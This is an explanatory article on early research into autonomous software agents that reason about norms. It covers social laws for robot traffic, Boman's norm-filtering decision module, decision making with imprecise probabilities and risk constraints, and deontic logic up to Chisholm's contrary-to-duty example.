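# Norms in artificial decision making: early work on autonomous agents that reason about obligations and permissions

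## What is a norm-aware agent, and why did researchers in the 1990s want one?

A norm-aware agent is a computer program that chooses its own actions and takes account of rules about what it ought to do. Research on such programs took shape in the second half of the 1990s, drawing on artificial intelligence and legal computing. AI researchers were building programs that could shop, schedule meetings and negotiate with little supervision, and researchers in legal computing had spent years putting laws and duties into logical form. Magnus Boman in Stockholm, Frank Dignum in the Netherlands, and Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi in Rome developed several of the early designs, but they disagreed about how much information about the rules the program itself should contain.

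An agent, in this literature, is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. In *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006) borrow a fuller description from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who describes an agent as something that reacts to its environment, takes the initiative, and interacts with other agents. Autonomy here means only that the program runs without direct intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Several agents that share an environment and affect one another make up a multi-agent system, such as a market of trading programs or a warehouse of robots.

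A norm is a rule or shared standard about what the members of a group ought to do, may do or must not do. Take a public library that lends a book for three weeks. The borrower has an obligation to bring it back by the due date, a prohibition on writing in the margins, and a permission to renew the loan once. The borrower can ignore the permission without doing anything wrong. The borrower can also ignore the obligation, in the plain sense that nothing stops a person from keeping the book, which is why libraries have fines. ("Norm" can also mean an average or a typical pattern. Boella and colleagues set that meaning aside, and so did the earlier researchers.)

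### Two accounts of how a program decides

When these researchers began, they could build on two main accounts of decision making, but neither offered an obvious way to include a library rule.

One is the maximising of expected value. The agent lists its options, lists the possible outcomes of each, and gives every outcome a probability p and a value v. The expected value of an option a is the sum of the products:

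EV(a) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The agent then takes the option with the highest sum. Suppose an agent is shopping for a used laptop that is worth 600 euros to its user. It has agreed to buy one for 500, but before it pays, another seller advertises the same machine for 450. Keeping the agreement yields a certain gain of 100. Switching yields a gain of 150 if the cheaper laptop is still available, which the agent thinks is 80 per cent likely. If that laptop has gone, the agent gains nothing, because the first seller will have found another buyer by then. The expected value of switching is 0.8 × 150 + 0.2 × 0 = 120. The agent switches because 120 is more than 100, and the calculation does not include its promise to the first seller.

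A designer can represent the promise as a penalty of 30 euros for backing out. The value of switching then falls to 90, and the agent keeps its word. But if the agent expects to escape the penalty half the time, the expected penalty is only 15, switching is worth 105, and the agent backs out again. The agent therefore keeps its promise only when the expected penalty is large enough. An economist may be content with that, but Boella and colleagues report a distinction by the sociologist Göran Therborn that suggests why others were not. Therborn separates acting for the sake of an end from acting because one wants to do the right thing, as people sometimes do.

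Conte (1999), in *Artificial social intelligence*, objected to such calculations for a different reason. An assistant that works for a person cannot simply calculate the best action from that person's preferences, because the order of those preferences changes with new information, and because people often refuse to trade one goal for another even when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. If goals are not interchangeable, the assistant cannot add them up on a common scale.

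The other account is the BDI agent, named after its beliefs, desires and intentions. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on planning into this computational architecture at the start of the 1990s. In this architecture, a belief is a stored statement about the world, a desire (or goal) is a stored description of a state the agent is to bring about, and an intention is a plan the agent has settled on.

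The program runs in a loop. It reads the latest events and updates its beliefs. It then generates options, which are plans that would respond to those events or serve its goals in the present circumstances. It deliberates over the options and adds the ones it selects to its intentions. It carries out the next step of an intention, checks for new events, and drops the intentions it has fulfilled or now believes to be impossible.

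Intentions give such an agent some stability. Once the shopping agent intends to buy from the first seller, it need not reconsider each time an advertisement appears, so it may keep its promise through inertia. But the intention serves only the agent's own goal. If the user decides against a laptop, the agent drops both the goal and the intention, and the loop has no record that the seller was counting on the sale.

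Researchers on dialogue systems had run into a similar difficulty. Most of their models derived what a speaker says from the speaker's goals and intentions. *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994) found that this did not satisfactorily explain why speakers follow the conventions of conversation. For example, people usually answer a stranger who asks the time, whether or not answering serves their own goals. The paper's solution was to give the system obligations as well as goals.

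### The practical worries

Some of the problems were physical. Two robots that each take the shortest route through a corridor will eventually meet head-on, even though each may be acting sensibly given its own goal. In 1992, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed that the designer prevent such conflicts in advance with a social law, a restriction on the actions open to all agents, like a rule to keep to the right. This works well when one designer controls every robot.

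*Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* deals with machines that different parties have programmed to pursue different goals. On an open network, no one can dictate the private strategy of a competitor's program, but designers can adjust the public rules under which the programs interact. A good choice of rules changes which strategies are worth programming.

The most vivid cases came from commerce. Conte recalls BargainFinder, an early shopping agent that several CD stores banned, possibly because its aims didn't benefit any particular store. An agent that trades for its user therefore has to satisfy both the user and the community in which it trades. Satisfying the user was already hard, because a useful assistant has to go beyond explicit requests, which requires knowing a good deal about the person's habits, interests and plans, some of it intimate. Conte breaks the user's trust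 down into several beliefs: that the assistant can do the task, has adopted the user's goal, has committed itself to the task, and will keep that commitment. Developers mostly addressed the problem of trust by letting users keep control, but an assistant that needs approval at every step saves little work. Conte saw a paradox in this approach, since people wanted more autonomous assistants and were getting solutions that reduced autonomy.

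Teams of agents could fail in their own ways. If three agents are moving a piano and one concludes that the stairs are too narrow, a purely private decision procedure lets it walk away and leave the other two holding the weight. Nicholas Jennings argued in 1993 that joint work needs conventions as well as commitments. Conventions are shared rules about when a member may reconsider its commitment and whom it has to tell. Conte adds that the more complicated a task's structure is, the more likely a local error becomes and the more it damages the overall result.

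Researchers were also concerned with access to shared resources, which involves permissions as well as duties. A file server has to determine who may read what, and an agent that holds personal data needs to represent what it may pass on and to whom.

Boella and colleagues describe the general problem as making the whole system efficient without taking autonomy from its members, and they list three remedies available at the time. Central control would work but would severely damage autonomy. Social laws build the control into each agent. Structural coordination includes letting agents learn norms. Conte mentions devices that don't change the agent's internal workings, such as third-party guarantees and the reputation mechanism in Kasbah, an electronic marketplace at the MIT Media Lab. These may have been an easier solution for many markets, but they still require agents, or at least designers,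 who can recognize bad conduct.

### From Kyoto to the journal issue of 1999

People in legal computing had been working on how to represent duties for other reasons. Their main product was the expert system, a program that applies stored rules to a case and explains its answer. The explanation mattered because, as *Is modal logic necessary or to be desired for expert systems in law?* (1996) notes, in law the justification of a solution tends to count for more than the solution. Many of these researchers used deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. A series of workshops brought them together with computer scientists roughly every two years, starting in Amsterdam in December 1991.

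John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, whom Boella and colleagues quote, argued in 1993 that deontic logic could help programmers because specifications of computer systems usually ignored the difference between how a system should behave and how it does behave. These specifications ruled out illegal behaviour that was still possible in practice, so they didn't say what should happen when it occurred.

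The two groups met on 10 December 1996 in Kyoto, at a workshop on norms, obligations and conventions held alongside the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems. Conte and Falcone (1996) wrote the six-page introduction to its papers. Boman contributed a paper on implementing norms through advice to the agent, and Dignum one on autonomous agents and social norms. Both authors returned to their subjects in the March 1999 issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, which became the usual point of reference for this early work. According to dblp's *Artificial Intelligence and Law, Volume 7*, a contents list in an online bibliography of computer science, the issue held seven papers over 113 pages:

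- Conte, Falcone and Sartor (1999), in *Agents and Norms*, introduce the collection and ask how to fill the gap between the two fields.
- Boman describes a decision module that advises agents and never suggests an action that violates a norm.
- Castelfranchi (1999), in *Prescribed mental attitudes in goal-adoption and norm-adoption*, argues that whoever issues a norm wants more than conforming behaviour: the addressee should also acknowledge the authority behind it.
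- Van der Torre and Tan (1999), in *Diagnosis and decision making in normative reasoning*, separate looking back for violations from looking ahead to goals.
- Dignum sorts norms into private, contract and convention levels and sketches a BDI architecture that includes them.
- Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad, in *Hohfeld in cyberspace and other applications of normative reasoning in agent technology*, apply deontic logic to the languages in which people program agents and agents communicate.
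- Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, treats obligations, taboos, conventions and pledges as varieties of one thing, the social commitment.

Boella and colleagues describe two sides to the gap in the editors' title. Legal theory and deontic logic supplied a theory of how norms govern the interaction of autonomous agents, but no model that tied the various social and normative concepts together. Research on multi-agent systems had to explain how an agent acquires a norm, how it can violate one, and how it can be autonomous while norms apply to it. For example, the shopping agent makes no choice if a rule fixes what it does, but if it is free to disregard the rule, the seller may wonder what the rule is for.

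Singh's paper suggests how this gap might be filled. Singh writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p), meaning that the debtor x owes it to the creditor y that the condition p will come about, within a group G that supplies the norms and settles disputes. In the laptop case, x is the shopping agent, y the first seller, G the marketplace, and p the condition that the seller has received 500 euros. The creditor comes from the legal tradition, in which a duty is owed to someone, and the group comes from multi-agent research. The BDI loop lacked this kind of social commitment, which Singh explicitly says cannot be reduced to an agent's internal commitments.

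Six operations act on a commitment. An agent can create it, discharge it by bringing about p, or cancel it under the group's policy for cancelling. The creditor or the group can release the debtor. The other two operations transfer the debt to a new debtor or the claim to a new creditor. An "ought" is then a special kind of commitment, which a member owes to the group as a whole and cannot cancel. Some commitments, such as not pushing into the line at a bus stop, don't need to be stated. The scheme is easy to read and makes backing out an ordinary event, subject to conditions. It is also unfinished. Singh gives no formal semantics and leaves out time for simplicity, so the scheme cannot properly represent a payment deadline.

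Much of the later work can be organized around three questions. The first is how to represent a norm. The easy way is to write it as a constraint on action, which works for obligations and prohibitions. Boella and colleagues point out that constraints do not seem to work for permissions. An agent with permission to use a file may use it or leave it alone, so it is hard to say what the permission would constrain.

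The simplest way for a norm to enter a decision is as a filter. *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* describes agents that choose the permissible act with the best outcome, where an act is impermissible if it leads to a state that the norms forbid. If the norms forbid a state in which the agent has broken an agreement, the shopping agent rules out breaking it without comparing 120 with 100. Alternatively, a norm can change the values the agent compares, as the penalty did, or create a goal that competes with the agent's other goals.

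The third question is whether the agent may break the norm. Suppose the shopping agent learns, after agreeing to the sale, that the first laptop is stolen. Most people would want it to back out. An agent with a strict filter cannot do so unless its designer foresaw the case and wrote an exception. But an agent that can back out for that reason may also back out for an expected gain of 20 euros.

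## Can norms be built in as limits on what an agent may do?

A designer can enforce many norms by removing the forbidden actions. The agent then chooses among the remaining actions and doesn't need to understand the norm. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz removed actions for all agents before the system ran, while Boman gave agents a decision module that removes options each time they face a choice.

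### Traffic laws for robots

Shoham and Tennenholtz gave a preliminary report on social laws in *On the Synthesis of Useful Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1992) and the full theory in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (1995). They had in mind places like a new building at Stanford, where a project planned to install about 100 mobile robots and let members of the department program them individually. No single programmer could plan for all of these robots, especially as people would keep adding and removing them. If the robots instead settled each conflict as it arose, they might have to negotiate at every step or flood a central controller with requests. A social law such as keeping to the right avoids both problems. Each programmer gives up plans that involve driving on the left and can rely on everyone else doing the same.

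Shoham and Tennenholtz studied robots on an n-by-n grid to find out how much such rules can achieve. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and two robots collide if they are at the same point. The robots receive destinations at random times. Restarting after a stop takes extra time and energy.

Their first law is for robots that cannot sense one another. Every robot has to keep moving along one fixed loop that passes through every point on the grid. All the robots move at the same speed in the same direction, so none catches up with another. These rules leave the robot's programmer nothing to decide. Each robot eventually reaches every destination, but the time this takes can grow with n². On a 100 by 100 grid, a robot whose destination is one point behind it on the loop has to travel 9,999 steps.

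The second law is for robots that can detect others one point away. It is more elaborate because simple traffic rules, such as giving way to a robot on the right, quickly lead to deadlock. The law lays a coarser grid of one-way streets over the original grid. Odd rows of the coarse grid run right, even rows left, odd columns down and even columns up. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first, and if there is a tie, the robot travelling along a column does. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block, it follows a prescribed route with a long wait on the way.

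Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the second law prevents all collisions when the number of robots is small compared with the grid. They also prove that if a robot alone on the grid could reach a goal in t steps, it has a plan under the law that takes about t + 2n steps. A destination n steps away therefore takes about three times as long to reach as it would on an empty grid. The extra energy is negligible for distant goals, because a waiting robot can switch off its engine. The law also leaves programmers a good deal of freedom. For example, a robot with several destinations can visit them in any order, and the designer of the law does not need to know why.

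The same article gives a general theory in which a constraint is a pair (a, φ), where a is an action and φ describes the states in which the law forbids it. A social law is a set of such constraints. The designer also lists the focal states, the situations an agent may need to leave or reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a legal plan that will take it to any other focal state, whatever the other agents legally do. A stricter law makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer actions for its own plan, so the designer has to balance the two.

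Finding a useful law is NP-complete, which places the task among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle in which one must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Shoham and Tennenholtz turn each clause into a step the agent must take. The action that stands for "x is true" succeeds only if the law forbids the action that stands for "x is false". A useful law for this agent therefore gives a solution to the puzzle.

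Suppose that only a few transitions can change any given state. A computer can then find a useful law in reasonable time if the number of focal states is fixed, each plan runs through a predictable sequence of states, and the plans are short. If any one of these three conditions is dropped, the problem is NP-complete again. Shoham and Tennenholtz did not see this as entirely bad news, because the designer has to find a law only once, before the system starts.

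The proofs assume that every agent obeys the laws. Under the first traffic law, a robot that breaks down stays where it is, and the robot behind it cannot see it and is not allowed to stop. Shoham and Tennenholtz asked how vulnerable such a society is to rogue agents and left the answer to later work. They also assumed that the designer knows in advance what the agents can do, which is often untrue on an open network.

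A social law gives an agent little help in choosing among several legal actions with uncertain results. The shopping agent may be forbidden to break an agreement and still have to choose among a dozen sellers it has not dealt with. Boman's design covers both the prohibition and the choice.

### An adviser that filters the options

Boman presented the method in Kyoto in 1996 and developed it in articles of 1997 and 1999. It works as follows:

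1. The agent describes its decision to the module. It lists its options, the possible outcomes of each, and whatever it knows about how likely and how good those outcomes are. This information may be vague.
2. The module discards every option that violates a norm. These norms apply to all agents in the system.
3. The module evaluates the remaining options and ranks them.
4. The module returns its advice, and the agent acts on it.

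Further constraints can then apply to one agent alone. For example, a marketplace might forbid every trading program from breaking an agreement, while one user also forbids their own agent from spending more than 550 euros. Such local constraints only narrow the agent's choices, so the user cannot use them to switch off a norm of the marketplace.

Boman wrote about "supersoft" agents, which can represent and evaluate vague and imprecise probabilities and values. The philosopher Per-Erik Malmnäs had earlier used the word for a version of decision theory. The approach suits agents that have to act quickly on poor information, which Boman considered the normal case.

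The word "normative" has two senses in this work. In decision theory, a normative model prescribes how a rational decision maker should choose, while a descriptive model represents how people actually choose. *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation* (Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer, 1997) uses the word in this sense. Elsewhere it means "concerning norms". Boman's "normative decision module" is normative in both senses, since it recommends rational choices and applies rules of conduct. But a module could be normative in only one sense. A decision theorist would still call a module normative if it only maximised expected value, although it might recommend that the shopping agent break its promise.

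The 1999 article introduced an example about robots that collect nuclear waste, and *Algebras for Agent Norm-Regulation* later worked it out with a set of eight norms. The robots move on a grid, one square at a time, and each tries to collect as much waste as possible per unit of time. Each robot is at the center of a protected zone of nine squares. One of the norms says that if two robots' zones do not overlap, neither robot may make a move that causes an overlap of two or three squares.

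Suppose two robots stand in the same row with two empty squares between them. Their zones touch but do not overlap. If the robot on the left moves one square to the right, the zones will share three squares, so the norm forbids the move. It does so even if that square holds more waste than any other within reach. The robot has to choose the best of its other moves. It does not weigh the waste against the danger of crowding its neighbour, because the forbidden move never enters the comparison. (The later paper is mainly about the algebra of such norms, which belongs with the other notations for obligations and permissions.)

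Boman, Davidsson and Younes (2013) tested a similar adviser on a practical decision in *Artificial Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Intelligent Buildings*, a paper from 1999 that went online in 2013. The setting is Villa Wega, a three-storey research laboratory in the Swedish town of Ronneby, where software agents control the heating and lighting. An agent in charge of a room tries to save energy, while other agents represent the preferences of the people who use it. In the test case, the room agent can adjust the temperature in four ways and does not know how warm it will be outside.

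Boman and colleagues call the adviser a pronouncer and place it outside the agents. A separate module inside each agent would answer faster, but it would make every agent much larger, which matters if the agents have to run on small devices around the building. The researchers also thought it would be extremely difficult for agents to formulate decisions themselves, so the pronouncer contains templates that people design in advance for likely situations, and the agent only fills in the numbers.

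Boman and colleagues ran the problem 10,000 times with each of three programs, and the slowest took 7.31 milliseconds on average to give its advice on a 167 MHz processor. This was a useful reply to researchers who thought decision analysis was too slow for agents acting in real time. However, the test used exact numbers, which the paper describes as unrealistic in many situations, and it did not include norms. The paper mentions filtering the advice by norms as something a pronouncer could do. The experiment shows that an agent can get advice without much delay, but it provides no evidence about how well the filter works.

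People in the building could still overrule the system, for example by switching off a light that an agent had decided should be on.

### Deciding with imprecise numbers

The third step of Boman's method requires comparing options when the agent has no exact figures. Boman developed the mathematics for this with Love Ekenberg and Mats Danielson in Stockholm. They doubted that exact figures were worth demanding. Ekenberg and colleagues cite a finding that most people cannot distinguish between probabilities from roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and warn that overprecise data about rare disasters can mislead.

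Their solution is to accept loose statements and translate them into inequalities:

| Statement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| "This outcome is probable" | 0.05 ≤ p ≤ 0.60, if the decision maker uses "probable" for that range |
| "The probability lies between a and b" | a ≤ p ≤ b |
| "The first outcome is more probable than the second" | p₁ > p₂ |

Statements about value work in the same way. The probabilities of each option's outcomes must also add up to 1. Ekenberg and colleagues call the list of outcomes, together with the constraints on probability and value, an information frame.

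The formula for expected value stays the same, but the probabilities and values can be any numbers that satisfy the constraints, so the result is a range. In the shopping example, with no penalty for breaking the agreement, the agent can keep the agreement for a certain gain of 100 euros, or switch and gain 150 if the cheaper laptop is still available. If the agent knows only that the chance of this is between 60 and 90 per cent, the expected value of switching is between 90 and 135 euros. The certain 100 falls inside that range, so neither option is better in every case.

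The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a cautious rule, which is to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Their rule favours keeping the agreement, because 100 is more than 90. Ekenberg and colleagues object that such a rule depends on the ends of the intervals, which are likely to be the least reliable part. Someone who says "between 60 and 90 per cent" has probably chosen the limits loosely and has more confidence in the middle.

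They therefore use contraction, which means gradually shrinking the intervals towards a central point and checking when one option becomes better throughout. In the laptop case the central point is 75 per cent. When the interval has shrunk by about 44 per cent, it runs from roughly 67 to 83 per cent, and the lowest expected value of switching reaches 100. With any further contraction, switching is better throughout the range. The more contraction is needed, the less firmly the information supports the result. If one option becomes better only when the intervals have almost vanished, the agent has little reason to trust that result.

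Danielson (1997), in *Computational Decision Analysis*, turned these ideas into a method and a software tool called DELTA. One sample problem has two options with three outcomes each, and all its figures are imprecise. The difference in expected value between the options initially ranges from −0.241 to 0.012, which mostly favours the second option. After a contraction of about 10 per cent, the second option is better in every remaining case, so Danielson considers the result very stable.

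In another, less reassuring example from Danielson, the difference between the two options runs from −0.100 to 0.050 before contraction. The midpoint, −0.025, slightly favours the second option. At 40 per cent contraction the midpoint is 0.005, which favours the first, and beyond about 67 per cent the first option is better across the whole range. The agent's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the outer parts of its estimates, which contraction cannot determine.

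These ranges are also hard to compute. Each term in the sum multiplies an unknown probability by an unknown value, so the standard methods for linear problems do not apply directly. Danielson found conditions under which those methods can still be used, and arranged four algorithms so that a fast one supplies an approximate answer that a slower one corrects. An agent that runs out of time therefore still has a reasonable answer. In his 1997 article, Boman discusses an algorithm with the same property, known as an anytime algorithm.

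### Ruling out options that are too risky

An option can have a good expected value and still carry a small chance of disaster. Other theorists had tried to address this by changing the expected value formula, for example by adding a term for regret or adjusting the probabilities. According to Ekenberg and colleagues, these replacements performed about as well as expected value at best, and some performed much worse. They concluded that no perfect rule exists. It seemed better to keep expected value and add rules that exclude unacceptable options before ranking the rest.

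A risk constraint is a rule of this kind. In the simplest version, the decision maker sets one threshold for value and another for probability, usually with values on a scale from 0 to 1. An option might be unacceptable, for example, if it has an outcome worth less than 0.10 with a probability above 0.15.

When information is imprecise, the rule has to specify what counts as crossing the thresholds. Ekenberg and colleagues define a risk constraint as a function S that maps sets of possible values to sets of possible probabilities. For a pair (α, β) in S, the information violates the constraint if the statements about value allow a value outside α and the statements about probability allow a probability outside β.

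Their example concerns the first outcome of the first option, with probability p₁₁ and value v₁₁. The constraint is that v₁₁ must not possibly be below 0.1 while p₁₁ is possibly above 0.3. In the notation above, α contains the cases where v₁₁ ≥ 0.1, and β those where p₁₁ ≤ 0.3. The agent has the following information:

- 0.1 ≤ p₁₁ ≤ 0.5 and p₁₂ ≥ 0.5
- v₁₁ ≤ 0.2 and v₁₂ ≥ 0.1

These statements are consistent with v₁₁ being 0, which is outside α, and with p₁₁ being 0.4, which is outside β. The option therefore violates the constraint.

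The definition is strict, because the mere possibility of a bad case rules an option out. For all the agent knows, p₁₁ might be 0.1 and v₁₁ might be 0.2, and then nothing would be wrong with the option. An agent with better information might show this and keep the option, but an agent that knows very little has to give up many options that are in fact harmless. Letting a value at the very end of an interval exclude an option is also at odds with the same researchers' use of contraction, which gives less weight to the ends. The difference makes some sense, since overlooking a possible catastrophe is usually worse than misjudging which of two acceptable options is slightly better.

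Ekenberg and colleagues suggest checking how easily a small change in the estimates would change the verdict. They describe a company whose managers reject any option with an outcome that may be worth less than 0.45 and may have a probability above 0.65. One option, installing protective equipment, has an outcome with a value between 0.40 and 0.60 and a probability between 0.20 and 0.70, so the managers have to reject it. But if they raise the lower limit of the value from 0.40 to 0.45, the option becomes acceptable. A sensible manager would probably look at the estimate again before rejecting the equipment.

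Several bad outcomes may also be acceptable one by one and unacceptable together. A constraint can therefore limit their total probability. Danielson calls such a limit a security level. It consists of a value threshold t and a probability s, which is the highest acceptable chance of an outcome worth less than t. An option violates the security level when the total probability of its acceptable outcomes is too low:

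Σ pₖ ≤ 1 − s, adding up only the outcomes for which vₖ ≥ t

The direction of the inequality follows from what s means. If the chance of a bad outcome must not exceed 5 per cent, then the acceptable outcomes need a total probability of at least 95 per cent. (An option exactly at the limit counts as a violation in this short formula. Danielson's full definition of dominance includes a further condition that lets it pass.)

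A numerical example in the thesis shows how the security level and expected value can disagree. Danielson compares two options, C1 and C3, with exact figures:

| Option | Outcomes (probability × value) | Expected value | Chance of a value below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.35 × 0.20, 0.45 × 0.55, 0.20 × 0.80 | 0.4775 | 0% |
| C3 | 0.25 × 0.15, 0.40 × 0.85, 0.10 × 0.05, 0.25 × 0.60 | 0.5325 | 10% |

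C3 has the higher expected value, but it has a 10 per cent chance of an outcome worth only 0.05. If the decision maker accepts no more than a 5 per cent chance of a value below 0.10, C3 fails. C1 passes, so the procedure selects C1.

Danielson also applies security levels to multi-agent systems, in an appendix that revises two earlier articles. One of them, Ekenberg, Danielson and Boman's *Imposing security constraints on agent-based decision support* (1997), starts from the idea that an agent may want to exclude strategies whose risk exceeds a set threshold.

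A decision module like Boman's could use the same mechanism, although security levels concern risk rather than duties to other agents. Boman and colleagues mention norms and risk constraints together as ways for a pronouncer to filter its advice. Norms would protect the group's interests, while risk constraints would reflect how cautious the decision maker is.

Risk constraints and norms are sometimes hard to tell apart. Ekenberg and colleagues imagine 1,000 people, two of whom face an extremely high probability of dying while the others face no risk. They compare this with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that kills everyone. The two situations can have equal expected utility, yet many people would find the first one unfair, particularly if all 1,000 people benefit equally. A decision maker who agrees can require that at least 100 people share the risk, which has the form of a risk constraint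 but expresses a view about how to treat people.

### What the filter guarantees

Boman's module never suggests an action that violates one of its norms. This keeps an agent within the norms only if the agent follows the advice, which Boman assumes, and describes its options correctly, because the module does not observe the world itself. If a waste-collecting robot is wrong about where its neighbour is, it may describe a forbidden move as harmless, and the module will not exclude it.

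The norms must also be in a form the module can test. A rule against moving too close to another robot is easy to test on a grid, but a rule against misleading a customer would be far harder, because the module would need information about what the customer already believes and how they are likely to understand the message. In Villa Wega, the designers avoided some of this difficulty by writing the decision templates themselves, though templates cover only situations that someone has foreseen.

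Filters also handle permissions poorly. A filter treats an action as permissible if no norm excludes it, so it cannot distinguish an action that someone has expressly permitted from one that nobody considered when writing the norms. A designer may want an agent to take expressly permitted actions freely, but to be careful or ask first about actions nobody considered.

Shoham and Tennenholtz offer a stronger guarantee in one respect, because they define a useful social law as one that both prevents conflict and leaves every agent a way to reach its goals. Boman's filter does not test for this, so norms that are each reasonable may together leave an agent unable to do its job. However, the filter can handle uncertain outcomes and differences between agents, and it can be used without first solving an NP-complete problem.

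People have to set the thresholds that the mathematics applies. In the company example the managers choose the figures, and in a multi-agent system the designer or whoever runs the decision module would choose them. Their choice can change the result. If the decision maker in Danielson's comparison of C1 and C3 accepts a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome instead of 5 per cent, C3 passes and is preferred to C1. Someone also has to decide which real events correspond to a value of 0.10 on the value scale. Users who see only the final advice may not realise that it depends on such judgments.

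Some of these judgments can make the limit less strict. One constraint in *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation* allows an option with a very poor outcome as long as another of its outcomes is very good. That may suit an investor, but it would be a strange way to treat a promise, because the agent could break its word whenever the possible gain was large enough.

A filter can also exclude every option. Ekenberg and colleagues recognise that a decision maker may have to choose even when all the options are undesirable. They suggest replacing the fixed thresholds with a sliding scale, so that the acceptable probability depends on how bad the outcome is. In their example, an outcome that may be worth 0.1 or less must have a probability below 0.4, while for a value of 0.5 the limit is 0.8. The scale allows finer distinctions but can still rule out every option. Contraction may help here too, because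 it shows how far the intervals must shrink before an option stops violating the constraint. A designer could use that figure to find the option closest to acceptable.

No such measure exists for an ordinary norm. A move either breaks the rule about protected zones or does not, and the module may not suggest a move that does. If every possible move breaks a norm, the module has no advice to give. Doing nothing can also be a violation, as it is for a robot under the first traffic law. Some researchers took such cases as a reason to let agents break norms deliberately, which Boman's agents cannot do as long as they follow the advice. Boman and Harko Verhagen went on to study how agents adapt to the norms of a group. A designer who keeps the strict filter can write an exception for each dead end they foresee, or rank the norms by importance so that the module drops the least important first.

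## How can obligations and permissions be written down so that an agent can reason with them?

Boman's filter checks only whether each option violates a norm, and discards those that do. An agent needs more than that check to work out what follows from several norms together, what to do after a violation, or which other agent has a right to complain. Most researchers who wanted agents to reason about these things began with deontic logic, and some soon added features it lacked.

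### Obligation as truth in every ideal world

Islamic scholars were comparing duty with necessity by the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006). What one must do resembles what must be true, and what one may do resembles what can be true. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright turned the comparison into a symbolic logic in *Deontic Logic* (1951), where he remarked that logicians had hardly treated these concepts. He defined the other concepts from permission, as Mintz-Woo notes in *G. H. von Wright* (2009). An act is forbidden if it is not permitted, and *The Logic of Morality* (2000) quotes his summary of obligation: "We ought to do that which we are not allowed not to do."

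Later logicians usually start from obligation and apply it to statements instead of acts. They write Op for "it is obligatory that p" and ¬ for "not", and define the rest:

- Permission: Pp = ¬O¬p (the opposite of p is not obligatory)
- Prohibition: Fp = O¬p (the opposite of p is obligatory)

Standard deontic logic adds three principles to ordinary logic:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
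- Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.
- Every logical truth is obligatory. Few logicians defend this as a claim about duty, but it keeps the mathematics simple.

The formulas get their meaning from possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Some worlds are ideal, meaning that everything the norms require is true in them, and the logic assumes that at least one ideal world exists. A statement is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world, permitted if it is true in at least one, and forbidden if it is true in none. The library's borrower returns the book on time in every ideal world, so returning it on time is obligatory. The borrower doesn't write in the book in any ideal world, so writing in it is forbidden. The borrower renews the loan in some ideal worlds but not in others, so both renewing and not renewing are permitted.

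The actual world need not be ideal, so p does not follow from Op ("p is obligatory"), although it would follow if p were necessary. A programmer can therefore record the difference between what should happen and what does happen, as Meyer and Wieringa had wanted.

A program cannot easily search through possible worlds. Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently found a shortcut. Anderson's version uses a marker s for "some norm has been violated", so Op ("p is obligatory") means that if p is false, s is necessarily true. In 1988 Meyer applied the idea to actions. An action is forbidden if performing it always leads to a state marked as a violation, and obligatory if omitting it always does. An agent that can compute the results of its actions can therefore check which are forbidden or obligatory.

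Even so, the standard logic leads to some strange conclusions. If an agent ought to mail a letter, it follows that the agent ought to mail the letter or burn it, because "mailed or burned" is true in every world where "mailed" is true. The Danish jurist Alf Ross published this example in 1941. Burning the letter would satisfy the derived obligation but violate the original one. The harm is therefore limited if the agent checks all its obligations before it acts, but a designer would still prefer to avoid the derived obligation.

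### Silence and express permission

Under the definition above, permission is just the absence of a prohibition, so everything is obligatory, forbidden or optional, and the norms have no gaps. Real rule books do have gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a website storing someone's search data before any law dealt with the practice. It was perhaps legally undecided whether this was permissible, and the standard logic cannot represent that. One remedy is to add an operator that means "according to this set of norms". The logic can then represent a set of norms that neither prohibits nor permits an act.

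Legal theorists disagreed about whether permission could be defined as the negation of an obligation. Von Wright came to believe that it could not, and Ross (1968) disputed this in *Directives and Norms*. According to Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, whom Singh discusses, an authority can permit something either by lifting a prohibition or by issuing a norm that grants the permission. Singh compares the first to removing a duty and the second to granting an immunity, which prevents others from changing the holder's position.

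The two kinds of permission are useful to an agent in different ways. Suppose an agent wants to copy a file. If it finds no prohibition among its norms, it can go ahead, but this conclusion may be wrong if its list of norms is incomplete, and a new prohibition can overturn it. If the owner has expressly permitted copying, the agent can cite that permission when another agent objects. The agent's reason for copying the file has to come from its goals, because neither kind of permission provides one.

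The same sentence can grant a permission or report a rule, depending on who says it. If a traffic officer with the authority to grant permission says "You may park here for one hour", the officer creates a permission, but a passer-by who says the same words is only reporting a rule. An agent that receives such a message should check whether the speaker has the authority to grant the permission or, if the speaker is only reporting a rule, whether the report is accurate.

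### Chisholm's neighbour

The best-known problem for the standard logic concerns obligations that apply because someone has violated another obligation. Logicians call these contrary-to-duty obligations. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the following example in 1963:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| It ought to be that Jones goes to help his neighbours. | Og |
| It ought to be that if Jones goes, he tells them he is coming. | O(g → t) |
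| If Jones does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. | ¬g → O¬t |
| Jones does not go. | ¬g |

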